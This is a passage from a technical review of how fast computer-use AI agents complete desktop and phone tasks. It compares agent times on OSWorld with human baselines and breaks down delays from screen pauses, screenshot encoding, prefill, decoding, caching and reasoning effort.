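On the short OSWorld tasks, eight of the 56 configurations had a mean time below the human median of 111.94 seconds. Six of those eight also scored above the students' 72.36%: four configurations of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 at low effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. Another 34 configurations took more than twice the human median. The median of the 56 mean times was about 265 seconds, 2.4 times the human median, though models tested at more settings count more heavily toward that figure.

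The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Study and task | Human time | Agent time | Agent ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhyankar and colleagues, line spacing | Under 30 s, expected | 12 min | Over 24 |
| Liu and colleagues, six groups of tasks | 11–48 s, practised experts | 83–1,260 s | 3–71 |
| Guan and colleagues, web controls | 4.8 s, better of two tries | About 18 s | 3.7 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, OSWorld, slowest | 112 s, newcomers' median | 752 s | 6.7 |
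| Aggarwal and colleagues, OSWorld, Astra low | 112 s, newcomers' median | 89.5 s | 0.8 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, OSWorld 2.0, Astra high | 1.6 h, estimated median | 15 min | 0.16 |

The shift from 24 times slower than people to six times faster is due partly to newer models and partly to a change in the people they were compared with. The experts in OSExpert-Eval had practised, while the OSWorld students were newcomers. A practised user would take roughly 16 seconds on a typical OSWorld task. Astra at low effort would be between five and six times slower than that, close to the bottom of the range that Liu and colleagues reported for much weaker agents. The fastest agents have therefore overtaken newcomers on these tasks, but there is no good evidence that they have overtaken people who do the same task every day.

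The lead over newcomers is also small. Astra's 89.5 seconds is 22 seconds below the human median, but the human figure covers the full original benchmark, while the agents did only 50 tasks. In tests of the method used to select those tasks, using the smaller set shifted mean times by an average of 31 seconds. Those tests used several slower models, and the error for a fast one is probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the lead.

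Comparing an agent's mean with a human median has the opposite effect and makes agents look slower, because the students' mean must have been well above their median. If one task in ten took the students 900 seconds and the others averaged 112 seconds, the human mean would be about 191 seconds, and 20 of the 56 configurations would be faster than the human figure, instead of eight.

Aggarwal and colleagues partly address this problem in an appendix by plotting each configuration's median time against the human median, which is a fairer comparison. Agents' times probably have a long upper tail too. If so, most of their medians would be lower than the means given here, and more than eight configurations could fall below the human line. The tasks still differ, because the human line comes from the full original benchmark.

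Partial credit makes less difference on OSWorld than on the longer tasks. Astra at low effort had a mean score of 90.8% and fully completed 87.2% of the tasks, which is still well above the students' rate. Its mean time works out to 103 seconds per completed task. Calculating the same figure for the students would require their mean time rather than their median.

People and agents also worked on different machines. The agents had to wait a fixed time after each action, while a person can start moving towards the next button as soon as it appears. The agents were also tested on the corrected version of OSWorld, which the students did not have.

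*Realtime-Bench* (October 2026) tests whether agents and people can complete tasks in real time, whereas *OSWorld*-style timings let them work for as long as they need. GPT-6 Astra at high effort did best among the models, but succeeded on all three attempts at only 36% of the tasks. On the web tasks, its success rate was 52.2%, compared with 7.3% for people. *Realtime-Bench* attributes this gap to people needing time to understand unfamiliar rules, while agents can read detailed instructions quickly. People had the advantage on tasks that depended on rapid perception and action.

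The model Jev-1.13.0 answered in under a second but succeeded on all three attempts at only 8% of the tasks.

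## Waiting for the screen, capturing it and locating the target

With the standard OSWorld software, an agent waits about two and a half seconds after a click for its next screenshot, and most of that is a deliberate pause. The time the model then takes to read the screenshot and find its next target depends on how many images the harness sends and whether it adds an accessibility tree.

### The pause after each action

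Aggarwal and colleagues timed each stage between issuing an action and receiving the next screenshot. The program that issued the actions ran in the same cloud environment as the desktop, so the times include very little network delay.

| Stage | Click | Escape key | Typing 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | 2.00 s | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |
| Sending and executing the action | 0.20 s | 0.19 s | 0.25 s |
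| Requesting and receiving the screenshot | 0.32 s | 0.52 s | 0.52 s |
| **Total** | **2.52 s** | **2.71 s** | **2.77 s** |

The pause accounts for 79% of the time for a click. The choice of action makes little difference to the time, since typing 100 characters takes only 0.06 seconds longer than pressing Escape. A person typing at the speed Burns and colleagues measured would need about 20 seconds for the same text.

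Without the pause, a screenshot could show the window as it was before the click, because a menu doesn't open instantly. The agent might then conclude that its click had missed and click again.

A two-second pause would take up about 5% of Kimi K3's average step at its highest effort, but a third of Claude Opus 5's much shorter step at low effort. Batching actions reduces the time spent on these pauses. GPT-6 Astra at low effort put more than three actions into each step, yet its environment time, excluding any waits the agent requested, was only 2.2 seconds per step, so the harness seems to have paused once per batch.

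The tests in *OSWorld 2.0* used a three-second pause after each action. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 191 single-call steps per task, so the pauses alone would have taken about nine and a half minutes per task. Agents also chose to wait longer, and these waits made up 13.9% of all their actions.

A fixed pause is too long for an application that responds at once and too short for one that needs five seconds. Some harnesses instead wait until the screen stops changing. *PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed phone agents that work this way, with the model running on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. The next usable screen appeared a median of 2.0 seconds after an action, but took more than 5.2 seconds in a tenth of the steps. Page load times on live websites also vary widely.

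### A faster desktop that slowed the agent down

Most of the delay is a pause, so removing it looks like an easy way to save time. To test this, Aggarwal and colleagues built FastCUA, a system with no fixed pause. It keeps the current screen in memory and encodes new frames in the background, so an image is ready when the agent requests one. It also executes the action and returns the screenshot in a single request, where the standard software uses two.

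These changes cut the median time from action to screenshot to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, depending on the action. A click takes longest because FastCUA holds the mouse button down for 25 milliseconds. The median was still under 40 milliseconds when the agent and the desktop ran in separate cloud environments, as in the real tests.

The team then ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort on the same 50 OSWorld tasks with both systems, five times each, and kept the agent's prompt the same. The table gives the averages per task.

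| | Standard | FastCUA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 75.74 s | 93.94 s |
| Waits the agent requested | 1.12 s | 4.74 s |
| Other environment time | 12.68 s | 0.34 s |
| **Task time** | **89.54 s** | **99.02 s** |
| Steps | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Actions | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Score | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Tasks took about 9 seconds longer with FastCUA. It removed more than 12 seconds of environment time, but the agent spent 18 more seconds on its own work and almost 4 more on waits it requested. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the fastest of the five FastCUA runs (94.0 seconds) was slower than the slowest standard run (92.1 seconds).

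In one trajectory, for example, the agent skipped a two-second pause after opening a Save As dialog, and FastCUA returned a screenshot before the application had drawn the dialog. The agent did nothing on the desktop until it requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and that one showed the dialog. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a wait of about 100 milliseconds would have been enough.

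Many of the extra steps were probably short checks like this one. The agent generated about 160 tokens per step with FastCUA, compared with about 270 with the standard system. But even a short check requires another model request, and the average step still took 11.5 seconds of agent time. The cost of model calls rose by 71%, from $0.53 to $0.91 per task.

The agent could have avoided the problem by requesting a brief wait after each action that opens something. It requested more waiting than before, but at the wrong moments and for the wrong lengths of time. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to models not having learned in training to work with desktops that respond at different speeds. They tested only one model at one effort setting, so other models might adapt better.

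A harness could also control the timing, for example by returning a screenshot as soon as the screen stops changing. This would save time when the screen responds quickly, without showing the agent an outdated window, but a screen with a video or an animated advertisement might never stop changing. The FastCUA experiment did not include such a harness.

Park and colleagues instead had the model work during the wait. Their system stores the screens that followed earlier actions. When the agent repeats an action, the system predicts the next screen, and the model starts working on it while the application is still responding. The system keeps the result only if the real screen matches the prediction, and a wrong prediction adds about 20 milliseconds.

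In the server tests, small models spent roughly half of each step waiting for the application, which left plenty of time to work ahead. But the predicted screen matched the real one in only about a fifth of steps, and the average saving was between 0.15 and 0.39 seconds per step. For one model, the saving rose from 0.27 seconds early in the run to 0.58 seconds near the end, as the system collected more screens. An agent that does similar tasks every day would benefit more than one that often works in new applications.

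### Capturing the screen and finding the target

Capturing a screenshot takes little time. Abhyankar and colleagues traced two agents and found that it took 1.7% of task time for Agent S2 and 0.4% for GTA1. The agents' separate grounding models, which locate the target on the screen, took 3.9% and 1.8% respectively.

The grounding model is quick because its input and output are small. It receives one screenshot and a short description, however long the task has run, and in Agent S2 it always returned 12 tokens. The planning model receives the whole history. Over the 39 tasks, GTA1's planning calls used 87 million input tokens, while its grounding calls used fewer than 4 million.

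These shares are low partly because the rest of each step was so slow. In the 48- and 90-second steps of the user-account task, grounding at its usual share would have taken a little under two seconds. A practised person needs a similar time to find a target and point at it, about 2.5 seconds according to the keystroke-level model. If an agent took only six seconds per step, a separate two-second grounding call would take up a third of that time. Models that do their own grounding avoid this extra call.

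A wrong location wastes far more time than the grounding call itself takes, because the agent may repeat the same failed click many times. When Abhyankar and colleagues included the steps wasted this way, grounding's share of GTA1's time rose from 2% to 12%.

Accessibility trees took much longer to capture than screenshots. Building a tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, partly because it covers hidden elements as well as visible ones. The LibreOffice programs were among the slowest because their windows contain so many elements. If an agent needed a new tree at every step, a 50-step task would take between 2.5 and 22 minutes longer. The tree can also add thousands of tokens to each prompt. Abhyankar and colleagues cut trees off at 10,000 tokens.

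A tree could still save time overall if it helped the agent finish in fewer steps. To test this, the team ran Agent S2 on one task in each of nine applications, using screenshots alone, screenshots with a tree, and screenshots with a tree and marks. Marks are labels drawn over the clickable elements so that the model can name an element instead of describing it. Drawing them took no significant time. The table shows how many steps the agent took, with a limit of 50.

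| Application | Screenshot | With tree | With tree and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| VLC (media player) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Chrome (browser) | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 | 10 |
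| **Total** | **161** | **216** | **136** |

Adding a tree increased the number of steps in five applications and reduced it in three. The agent reached the 50-step limit in all three LibreOffice programs, so the true increase may have been larger. Adding marks as well brought the total below that for screenshots alone, but only because of GIMP. In the other applications, the agent took 112 steps with screenshots alone and 124 with trees and marks.

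These results cover only one task per application, so they can't show which kind of observation suits which program. Abhyankar and colleagues think the mixed results for marks probably depend more on the task than on the application. The effect of trees on time is clearer. In Calc, marks saved four steps and left ten. If the agent built a new tree for each remaining step, and each tree took 20 seconds, it would have spent 200 seconds on trees. The four saved steps would have had to take 50 seconds each to make up for that.

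### Reading a screenshot

Before a language model can process a screenshot, a component called a vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, which the model processes alongside the text. *ReVision* (Abaskohi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,769 patches per OSWorld screenshot. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, each patch would cover a square about 27 pixels wide, roughly the size of a toolbar icon.

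Many harnesses also send earlier screenshots, so the model can see what has changed. With five screenshots, the model in *ReVision* read about 15,000 tokens per step on OSWorld, and more than 90% of them came from images.

These tokens add time at three stages. The vision encoder processes each image, and the language model reads the resulting tokens during prefill. The model also keeps a KV cache of intermediate results for every token it has read and consults it each time it generates a new token, so more screenshots can slow decoding too. The cache also takes up memory. *STaR-KV* (2026) gives a figure of 76 GB for a seven-billion-parameter model with five screenshots, which nearly fills an 80 GB graphics processor. According to *ST-Lite* (2026), the cache often reaches several gigabytes within fifty steps and becomes the main factor in decoding time on hardware with limited memory.

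Agents often reprocess parts of the screen that haven't changed. Between consecutive OSWorld screenshots, 56% of image patches stayed the same on average. On phone benchmarks the figure was under 40%, perhaps because a tap more often replaces the whole screen.

### Reusing and removing image tokens

The simplest way to save time is to avoid encoding the same screenshot twice. Earlier screenshots are included in the history at later steps, and most harnesses encode them again each time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Where and How to Prune*, stored the encoded version and reused it. They tested this and several alternatives with a two-billion-parameter model on AITW, a set of recorded phone tasks, keeping up to four earlier screenshots.

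| Earlier screenshots | Encoding per step | Prefill per step | Whole test | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded again each time | 212 ms | 193 ms | 108.5 min | 70.35% |
| Encoded once and reused | 70 ms | 203 ms | 95.7 min | 70.30% |
| Shrunk to 80% of width and height | 152 ms | 145 ms | 97.7 min | 69.65% |
| 36% of patches removed at random | 162 ms | 149 ms | 98.0 min | 68.59% |
| Left out | 68 ms | 152 ms | 76.6 min | 64.53% |

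Reusing the encoded screenshots cut encoding time by two-thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. The whole test ran only 12% faster, although computation fell by 31.5%. Leaving out the history saved much more time but caused the model to make more mistakes. In real use, those mistakes could lead to extra steps and cancel out the time saved.

The test used recorded screens, so the agent never had to wait for an application. The saving of about 0.14 seconds per step would be a smaller proportion of a step in a live application. It would make little difference to a desktop agent that pauses for two seconds and waits several more for the model at each step.

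Removing tokens inside the language model can also save little total time. Park and colleagues tested FastV, a general method that discards half of the visual tokens after the model's first two layers. Across three models on a server and one smaller model on three mobile or embedded devices, the whole step ran only 1.01 to 1.10 times as fast with FastV as without it. FastV also reduced the success rate on the three devices, including a drop from 19.4% to 11.8% on the Galaxy phone.

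The timings from that phone explain the small gain. In the initial measurements, an average step consisted of 2.6 seconds of prefill, 6.0 seconds of decoding and 2.5 seconds of waiting for the next screen. Even if prefill took no time, the step would be only 1.3 times as fast. FastV saves much less than the full 2.6 seconds because the vision encoder and the first two layers still process every token.

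Reusing the KV cache saved more. At each new step, Park and colleagues keep the stored results for screenshots that are still in the history and adjust them for their new positions in the prompt. This cut prefill time from 1.25 to 0.84 seconds for a model that keeps three screenshots, and from 1.76 to 1.05 seconds for one that keeps five. These savings are 7% and 11% of the whole step. A third model, which sees only the current screenshot, gained almost nothing.

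Li and colleagues argue that such reuse is safe only when everything earlier in the prompt stays the same. Once the oldest screenshot drops out, the stored results for the others still reflect an image that is no longer in the prompt. Park and colleagues accept that their method is an approximation. In their tests, success rates were similar with and without the full system, so the error seems to have done little harm on short phone tasks. Longer tasks would be a harder test because many screenshots enter and leave the history.

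Other methods keep only part of the cache. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) reports that ST-Lite, which keeps 10–20% of it, left prefill unchanged but made decoding 2.45 times as fast and the whole process 1.40 times as fast. This implies that decoding originally took just under half the total time. The method therefore helps most when the model writes a long answer and has many screenshots in its history.

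Researchers disagree about which visual tokens an agent can do without. Blank background made up 64% of the patches in the four benchmarks that Li and colleagues studied, but they found that models still needed some of it, partly because it helps the models judge where things are on the screen. *AQuaUI* (2026) uses the layout of the screen to reduce the number of tokens without retraining the model. It divides the image with a quadtree, a structure that uses large squares for plain areas and small ones for detailed areas.

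*ReVision* removes patches that have not changed since the previous screenshot, including those in the current one. This cut the number of tokens per step on OSWorld from 15,071 to 6,963 and raised the success rate from 32.3% to 34.0%. But Li and colleagues found that removing tokens from the current screenshot badly hurt performance. The results may differ because Abaskohi and colleagues trained the *ReVision* model on screenshots with missing patches, so it could learn to look for the missing parts in earlier images. When they discarded half of the patches at random instead of unchanged ones, the success rate fell to 27.8%.

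Choosing which patches to keep took about 22 milliseconds. Abaskohi and colleagues report how many tokens and steps their method saved, but not how much time. Halving the number of tokens doesn't halve the step latency, since the vision encoder still processes the full screenshot and the model still has to write its answer.

All of these results come from models that the researchers could modify internally. A developer who uses a commercial model through its provider can send fewer or smaller screenshots, but can't remove tokens inside the model or edit its cache. The provider may already use similar methods, in which case the published task times already reflect them.

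### Screens that keep moving

An agent usually sees one still image per step and misses whatever happens between images. This rarely matters in a spreadsheet, which stays the same until someone edits it. Six of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* involve a screen that changes continuously.

In one of them, the agent has to book a trip on a website where a promotional pop-up keeps moving. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. If the pop-up drifted at 20 pixels per second and the agent took six seconds to respond, the click would land 120 pixels from the button. A person can watch the pop-up and adjust their aim while moving the mouse.

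Faster screenshots would do little to solve this, because most of the delay comes from the model. GPT-6 Astra at low effort spent about 13 seconds of agent time on each step in the standard OSWorld test, so even a screenshot that arrived instantly would be well out of date by the time the agent clicked. Agents had a related problem in another *OSWorld 2.0* task, where they tried to reconstruct a video edit from a few still frames and lost the timing of the transitions between clips.

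## The model's share of each step

An agent would still have to wait for its model even if the desktop responded instantly. Agent time made up 85% of the average OSWorld task for GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and prefill and decoding took 77% of each step in the phone agent that Park and colleagues timed. Model calls took an even larger share in the two 2025 agents that Abhyankar and colleagues traced. The table shows each stage's average share of task time.

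| Stage | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | None |
| Judging | None | 22.5% |
| Retrieval | 3.1% | None |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Screenshot | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Executing actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The published shares for Agent S2 add up to about 97%. Planning and reflection together take between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on the application.

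### What each call does

Agent S2 starts a task with one retrieval call, in which the model writes an overall plan from the user's request and notes on similar past tasks. At each step, the planning call receives the current screenshot and the task history, and returns a description of the next action. After the action, the reflection call receives the new screenshot and the history, and returns an assessment of whether the action worked.

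The large calls can't overlap because reflection depends on the result of the action, and the next planning call depends on the reflection. Planning takes more time than reflection overall because Agent S2 also makes a new plan whenever it finishes part of the task.

GTA1 makes four planning calls at once before the judge chooses a plan. This takes much less time than running them in sequence, but the judge has to wait for the slowest call. Suppose a planning call takes 10 seconds half the time and 20 seconds the other half. One call would take 15 seconds on average. Four parallel calls would all finish in 10 seconds only one time in 16, so the average wait would be 19.4 seconds.

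Retries can make the wait longer. GTA1 repeats any planning call that returns no valid action, so a step can take 4 to 12 planning calls. The judge then adds another large call before anything happens on the screen. GTA1 was more accurate than Agent S2 overall, but it had twice the step limit, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much the extra plans and the judge helped.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

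A model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. When it reads the prompt (prefill), it processes many tokens together, so the hardware can load a block of the model's weights once and use it for all of them. When it writes its output (decoding), each new token depends on the one before, so the hardware normally has to load the weights again for every token.

In *Tandem*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) timed both phases for a four-billion-parameter model on a phone chip. When the agent received a text description of the screen, its prompt averaged 648 tokens and its answer about 14. Reading the prompt (prefill) took 0.58 seconds, and writing the answer (decoding) took 0.54. They estimated that the model took about 1.3 milliseconds to read a token and about 39 milliseconds, or 30 times as long, to write one.

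Adding a screenshot made the step 4.1 times as long. The vision encoder took 1.70 seconds to turn the image into tokens, and the model took another 1.66 seconds to process them.

Each phase's share of the time depends on how many screenshots the prompt includes and how much the model writes. Park and colleagues tested three eight-billion-parameter models on the same server.

| Model | Screenshots in prompt | Prefill | Decoding |
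|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1 | 0.45 s | 2.47 s |
| MAI-UI | 3 | 1.25 s | 2.15 s |
| GUI-Owl | 5 | 1.76 s | 1.24 s |

Prefill took longer than decoding only for GUI-Owl, which read the most screenshots and spent the least time writing.

Reasoning makes answers much longer. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares two versions of an agent on tasks such as setting a spreadsheet cell to 100. The version that reasons before acting wrote about 1,500 characters per step, and the other wrote about 217. At roughly four characters per token and 100 tokens per second, decoding would take about four seconds per step with reasoning and half a second without it.

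Abhyankar and colleagues attribute most of the time for planning, judging and reflection to prefill (reading the prompt), because the prompts are long. Their token counts give some reason to doubt this for GTA1. When planning, GTA1 read about 8.5 tokens for every token it wrote. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter text model on a data-centre processor read between 10,000 and 13,000 tokens per second and wrote between 20 and 190. At those speeds, reading 8.5 tokens takes less than a millisecond and writing one takes at least five milliseconds.

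The comparison is rough because o3 is a different model on unknown hardware and also had to process images, but decoding probably took a substantial part of GTA1's planning time. Prefill is a more plausible explanation for Agent S2, because GPT-4.1 doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers.

### Why late steps take longer

Steps late in a task could take up to three times as long as early ones. Both agents sent the history of all previous steps with every planning call, so the prompt at step 10 contained the screenshots, plans and any reflections from the first nine steps.

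If the fixed instructions take *b* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens, the prompt at step *k* has about *b* + *gk* tokens. Over a task of *N* steps, the model reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(b+gk) = Nb + \frac{gN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Because of the second term, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of history the model has to read.

Suppose each step adds 3,000 tokens, about the size of one desktop screenshot. Leaving out the fixed instructions, the prompt reaches 150,000 tokens at step 50, and the model reads 3.8 million tokens over the whole task. If the harness keeps only the last five screenshots and no other history, no prompt exceeds 15,000 tokens and the total falls to 720,000, but the agent may lose information it needs later.

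A long history can also slow decoding, because it enlarges the KV cache. Shortening the history can save only the time that the history adds. If an early step takes 15 seconds and a late one takes 45, that is at most 30 seconds on the late step.

### Reusing what the model has already read

Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so processing it all again is wasteful. With prefix caching, the server keeps its results from the previous call. If the new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens, the model only has to process the tokens that follow.

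Processing only the new tokens at each step can save a lot of time. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* found that coding agents added about 350 tokens per turn to conversations that reached 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. At the speeds it measured, processing a 30,000-token prompt from the start would take two to three seconds, while processing only the 350 new tokens would take less than a tenth of a second. A desktop agent adds more at each step because every screenshot is about 3,000 tokens, but processing one would still take well under a second at the same speeds, not counting the vision encoder.

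Commercial services have shown smaller gains. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-search agents on four models, with 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. All the agents had a 10,000-token system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of every call. The table shows how much each method reduced the wait for the first part of the answer, compared with no caching. Negative numbers mean a longer wait.

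| Model | Whole conversation | System prompt only | Tool results left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8% | 22.9% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 6.1% | −2.9% |
| GPT-4o | −8.8% | 30.9% | 28.1% |

Caching the whole conversation made GPT-4o slower. Lumer and colleagues think this is probably because storing new tool results takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by reusing old ones.

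Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) gives a much higher figure, a latency reduction of up to 85% for long prompts. That is a maximum, and a 10,000-token system prompt may be too short to come close to it. The wait for the first part of an answer also includes network delays and queueing, which caching can't remove. That wait leaves out most of the decoding, so caching would usually save a smaller percentage of the time for a complete call than the table suggests. These agents read text, so the results may not carry over to agents that read screenshots.

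Screenshot agents lose much of the benefit of prefix caching if the harness drops the oldest screenshot at each step, because the server can't reuse results for anything after the first change in the prompt.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, describes a harness that keeps up to 20 screenshots and drops them in blocks. When a 21st arrives, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a short line of text. The agent's earlier reasoning and actions stay in the prompt. For the next nine steps, the harness only adds to the end of the prompt, so the server can reuse everything before the new material. The paper credits the principle to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026).

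At 3,000 tokens per screenshot, if a harness always keeps the latest 20, the model would process 60,000 screenshot tokens at every step, or 600,000 over ten steps. With the block method, the model processes 33,000 at the step when the harness drops the old screenshots and 3,000 at each of the next nine, for a total of 60,000. This cuts the screenshot tokens processed by 90%, but it would cut the time by less because the model still has to generate its answers.

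Other changes to a prompt can prevent cache reuse. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends putting tool definitions and the system prompt first, with the growing conversation after them. It also recommends making any change of model or reasoning effort when the harness compacts the conversation, because compaction already forces the server to replace much of the cache.

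The model's design also affects the time per step. Most layers of the phone model in *Tandem* save memory by keeping a running summary of the prompt instead of separate results for every token. The server can't remove later tokens from this summary, so it needs a copy from the point where the old and new prompts diverge. Standard software saved copies at points that suit chat conversations, so the phone reread an average of 111 tokens per step, which took about 0.14 seconds. Chen and colleagues fixed this by saving a copy where consecutive prompts usually diverge.

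*ST-Lite* showed that compressing the stored history can speed up decoding, with little or no loss of accuracy in two tests. With a fifth of the cache, it scored 42.2% on finding small targets in professional software, compared with 42.3% with the full cache. On recorded phone tasks, the share of correct steps rose slightly, from 18.2% to 20.1%.

### How quickly the model writes

In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at low effort generated an average of 1,579 tokens per OSWorld task and used 75.7 seconds of agent time, or about 21 tokens per second. This is lower than the model's actual generation speed because agent time also includes everything else that happens between actions.

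Aggarwal and colleagues also estimated how long tasks would take if every model generated 100 tokens per second and agent time consisted only of generating tokens. Astra's 1,579 tokens would take about 16 seconds. With 13.8 seconds of environment time, the whole task would take about 30 seconds instead of 89.5.

The other 60 seconds of agent time could come from slower decoding, prefill, network delays, queueing at the provider or the harness's own work. The study doesn't separate them. There may also have been more model calls than the 5.9 counted steps, because Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, which requests screenshots explicitly, and a request for a screenshot alone doesn't count as a step.

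The benefit of faster hardware depends on this missing breakdown. If Astra wrote 21 tokens per second, raising its speed to 100 would save a minute per task. If it already wrote 100 tokens per second, doubling that speed would save only 8 seconds, or 9% of the task time.

Tests on small devices show that hardware can affect the two phases differently. Park and colleagues ran the same two-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Orin Nano (a small computer for running AI models) and two phones.

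| Device | Prefill | Decoding | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 2.0 s | 14.4 s | 19.7 s |
| Xiaomi 15 | 4.1 s | 8.2 s | 15.1 s |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra | 2.8 s | 5.1 s | 10.9 s |

The Jetson was the fastest at reading the prompt (prefill) and by far the slowest at generating output (decoding). The phones stored the model's weights in about half as much memory, which probably explains part of their advantage in decoding. A step took 45% less time on the Galaxy than on the Jetson, even though prefill took longer.

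Software can also speed up decoding without changing the answer. Agents often repeat phrases, and in a simulation of ordinary phone use, 64% of the model's output consisted of sequences it had written before. Park and colleagues' system finds an earlier output from a similar situation and proposes the next few tokens from it. The model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mismatch. This is faster because the hardware can load the weights once for several tokens. On the server, this method helped cut decoding from 2.47 to 0.64 seconds for Qwen3-VL, from 2.15 to 0.61 for MAI-UI and from 1.24 to 0.23 for GUI-Owl.

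The same idea can slow a step down when answers are short. When Chen and colleagues turned on a similar feature in existing phone software, the average step went from 1.85 to 2.52 seconds. Most of the increase came from an extra 0.61 seconds of prefill, which the software needed so that it could undo wrong guesses. An answer of 14 tokens was too short for the feature to save that much time. Their own system avoids most of the extra work and, together with its other changes, reduced step latency by 30% for text descriptions and 16% for screenshots.

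### When more reasoning saves time

Raising the reasoning effort usually makes each answer longer but can also reduce the number of model calls. Aggarwal and colleagues tested two Gemini models at three effort settings. The last column divides task time by the number of calls, so its figures include the wait for the desktop.

| Model and benchmark | Effort | Score | Mean time | Model calls | Tokens | Time per call |
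|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OSWorld | Low | 33.6% | 492 s | 56.0 | 1,598 | 8.8 s |
| | Medium | 57.6% | 268 s | 32.5 | 4,125 | 8.2 s |
| | High | 59.6% | 337 s | 37.9 | 5,167 | 8.9 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld | Low | 91.6% | 127 s | 18.5 | 1,564 | 6.9 s |
| | Medium | 91.6% | 250 s | 29.1 | 5,365 | 8.6 s |
| | High | 87.6% | 348 s | 39.1 | 8,789 | 8.9 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OSWorld 2.0 | Low | 35.3% | 1,387 s | 128.8 | 19,840 | 10.8 s |
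| | Medium | 59.9% | 2,052 s | 169.7 | 49,532 | 12.1 s |
| | High | 60.2% | 3,059 s | 218.5 | 72,149 | 14.0 s |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds at low effort and 268 at medium, although it generated more than twice as many tokens at medium. At low effort it often repeated actions that didn't work, so it needed 56 calls, compared with 32.5 at medium.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 29 tokens per call at low effort and about 127 at medium, yet the low-effort calls took slightly longer. They should have been much shorter if writing tokens took most of the time. The standard pause after each action explains some of the fixed time, and longer histories may have slowed the low-effort calls. But for this model, reading prompts and waiting for the service probably took more time than writing tokens. If so, eliminating a call would save far more time than shortening its answer.

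Extra reasoning did not improve the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the short tasks. From low to medium effort, the score stayed at 91.6% while the time nearly doubled, because the number of calls rose by 57% and the time per call by 25%. The score was lower at high effort, but only by the equivalent of two of the 50 tasks, which is weak evidence that more reasoning hurts.

On the much longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks, raising effort from low to medium increased the score from 35.3% to 59.9% and the average attempt time by 11 minutes, or 48%. High effort took another 17 minutes and raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. Medium was the most efficient setting, with a mean time divided by score of 57 minutes per task's worth of credit, compared with 65 at low effort and 85 at high.

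The best setting for GPT-6 Astra also depended on the tasks. On OSWorld, its score stayed between 89.6% and 91.6% at every effort setting, while its time rose from about 90 seconds at low and medium effort to 127 at the highest. On OSWorld 2.0, going from medium to high effort took 10% more time and raised the score by 7.8 points. Going from high to the highest setting took 35% more time and added only 1.9 points.

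A model doesn't always take longer at a higher effort setting. On OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 121 seconds at medium effort, scoring 79.6%, and 108 seconds at its highest setting, scoring 81.6%. It took about the same number of steps at both settings but generated fewer tokens at the highest.

Output length is also a poor guide to success across models. *Qwen-CUA* reports that its model scored 86.2% on OSWorld with about 3,600 tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0% with a similar number of tokens and 83.3% with 21,800. At 100 tokens per second, the extra tokens would add about three minutes per task for a gain of 3.3 percentage points.

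### Effort on tasks that every setting solved

The averages above include failed attempts. The next table gives mean times in seconds for only the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that each model fully completed at every setting in the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

| Model | Tasks | Minimal | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | Not tested | 1,291 | 1,364 | 3,025 | Not tested |
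| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | Not tested | 792 | 753 | 817 | 1,132 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 | 833 | 1,183 | 1,009 | 907 | 1,546 |

On these five tasks, Gemini and Astra each took about as long at medium effort as at low effort. Gemini was 6% slower at medium effort on these tasks but 48% slower on all 52, so most of the extra time went to other tasks, including some it failed to complete at low effort.

At high effort, Gemini took more than twice as long on tasks it could already solve at low effort. It generated about 2.5 times as many tokens and took 191 steps instead of 116. Astra took 43% longer at its highest setting than at low effort. It took only eight more steps, but generated 82% more tokens and carried out 52% more actions.

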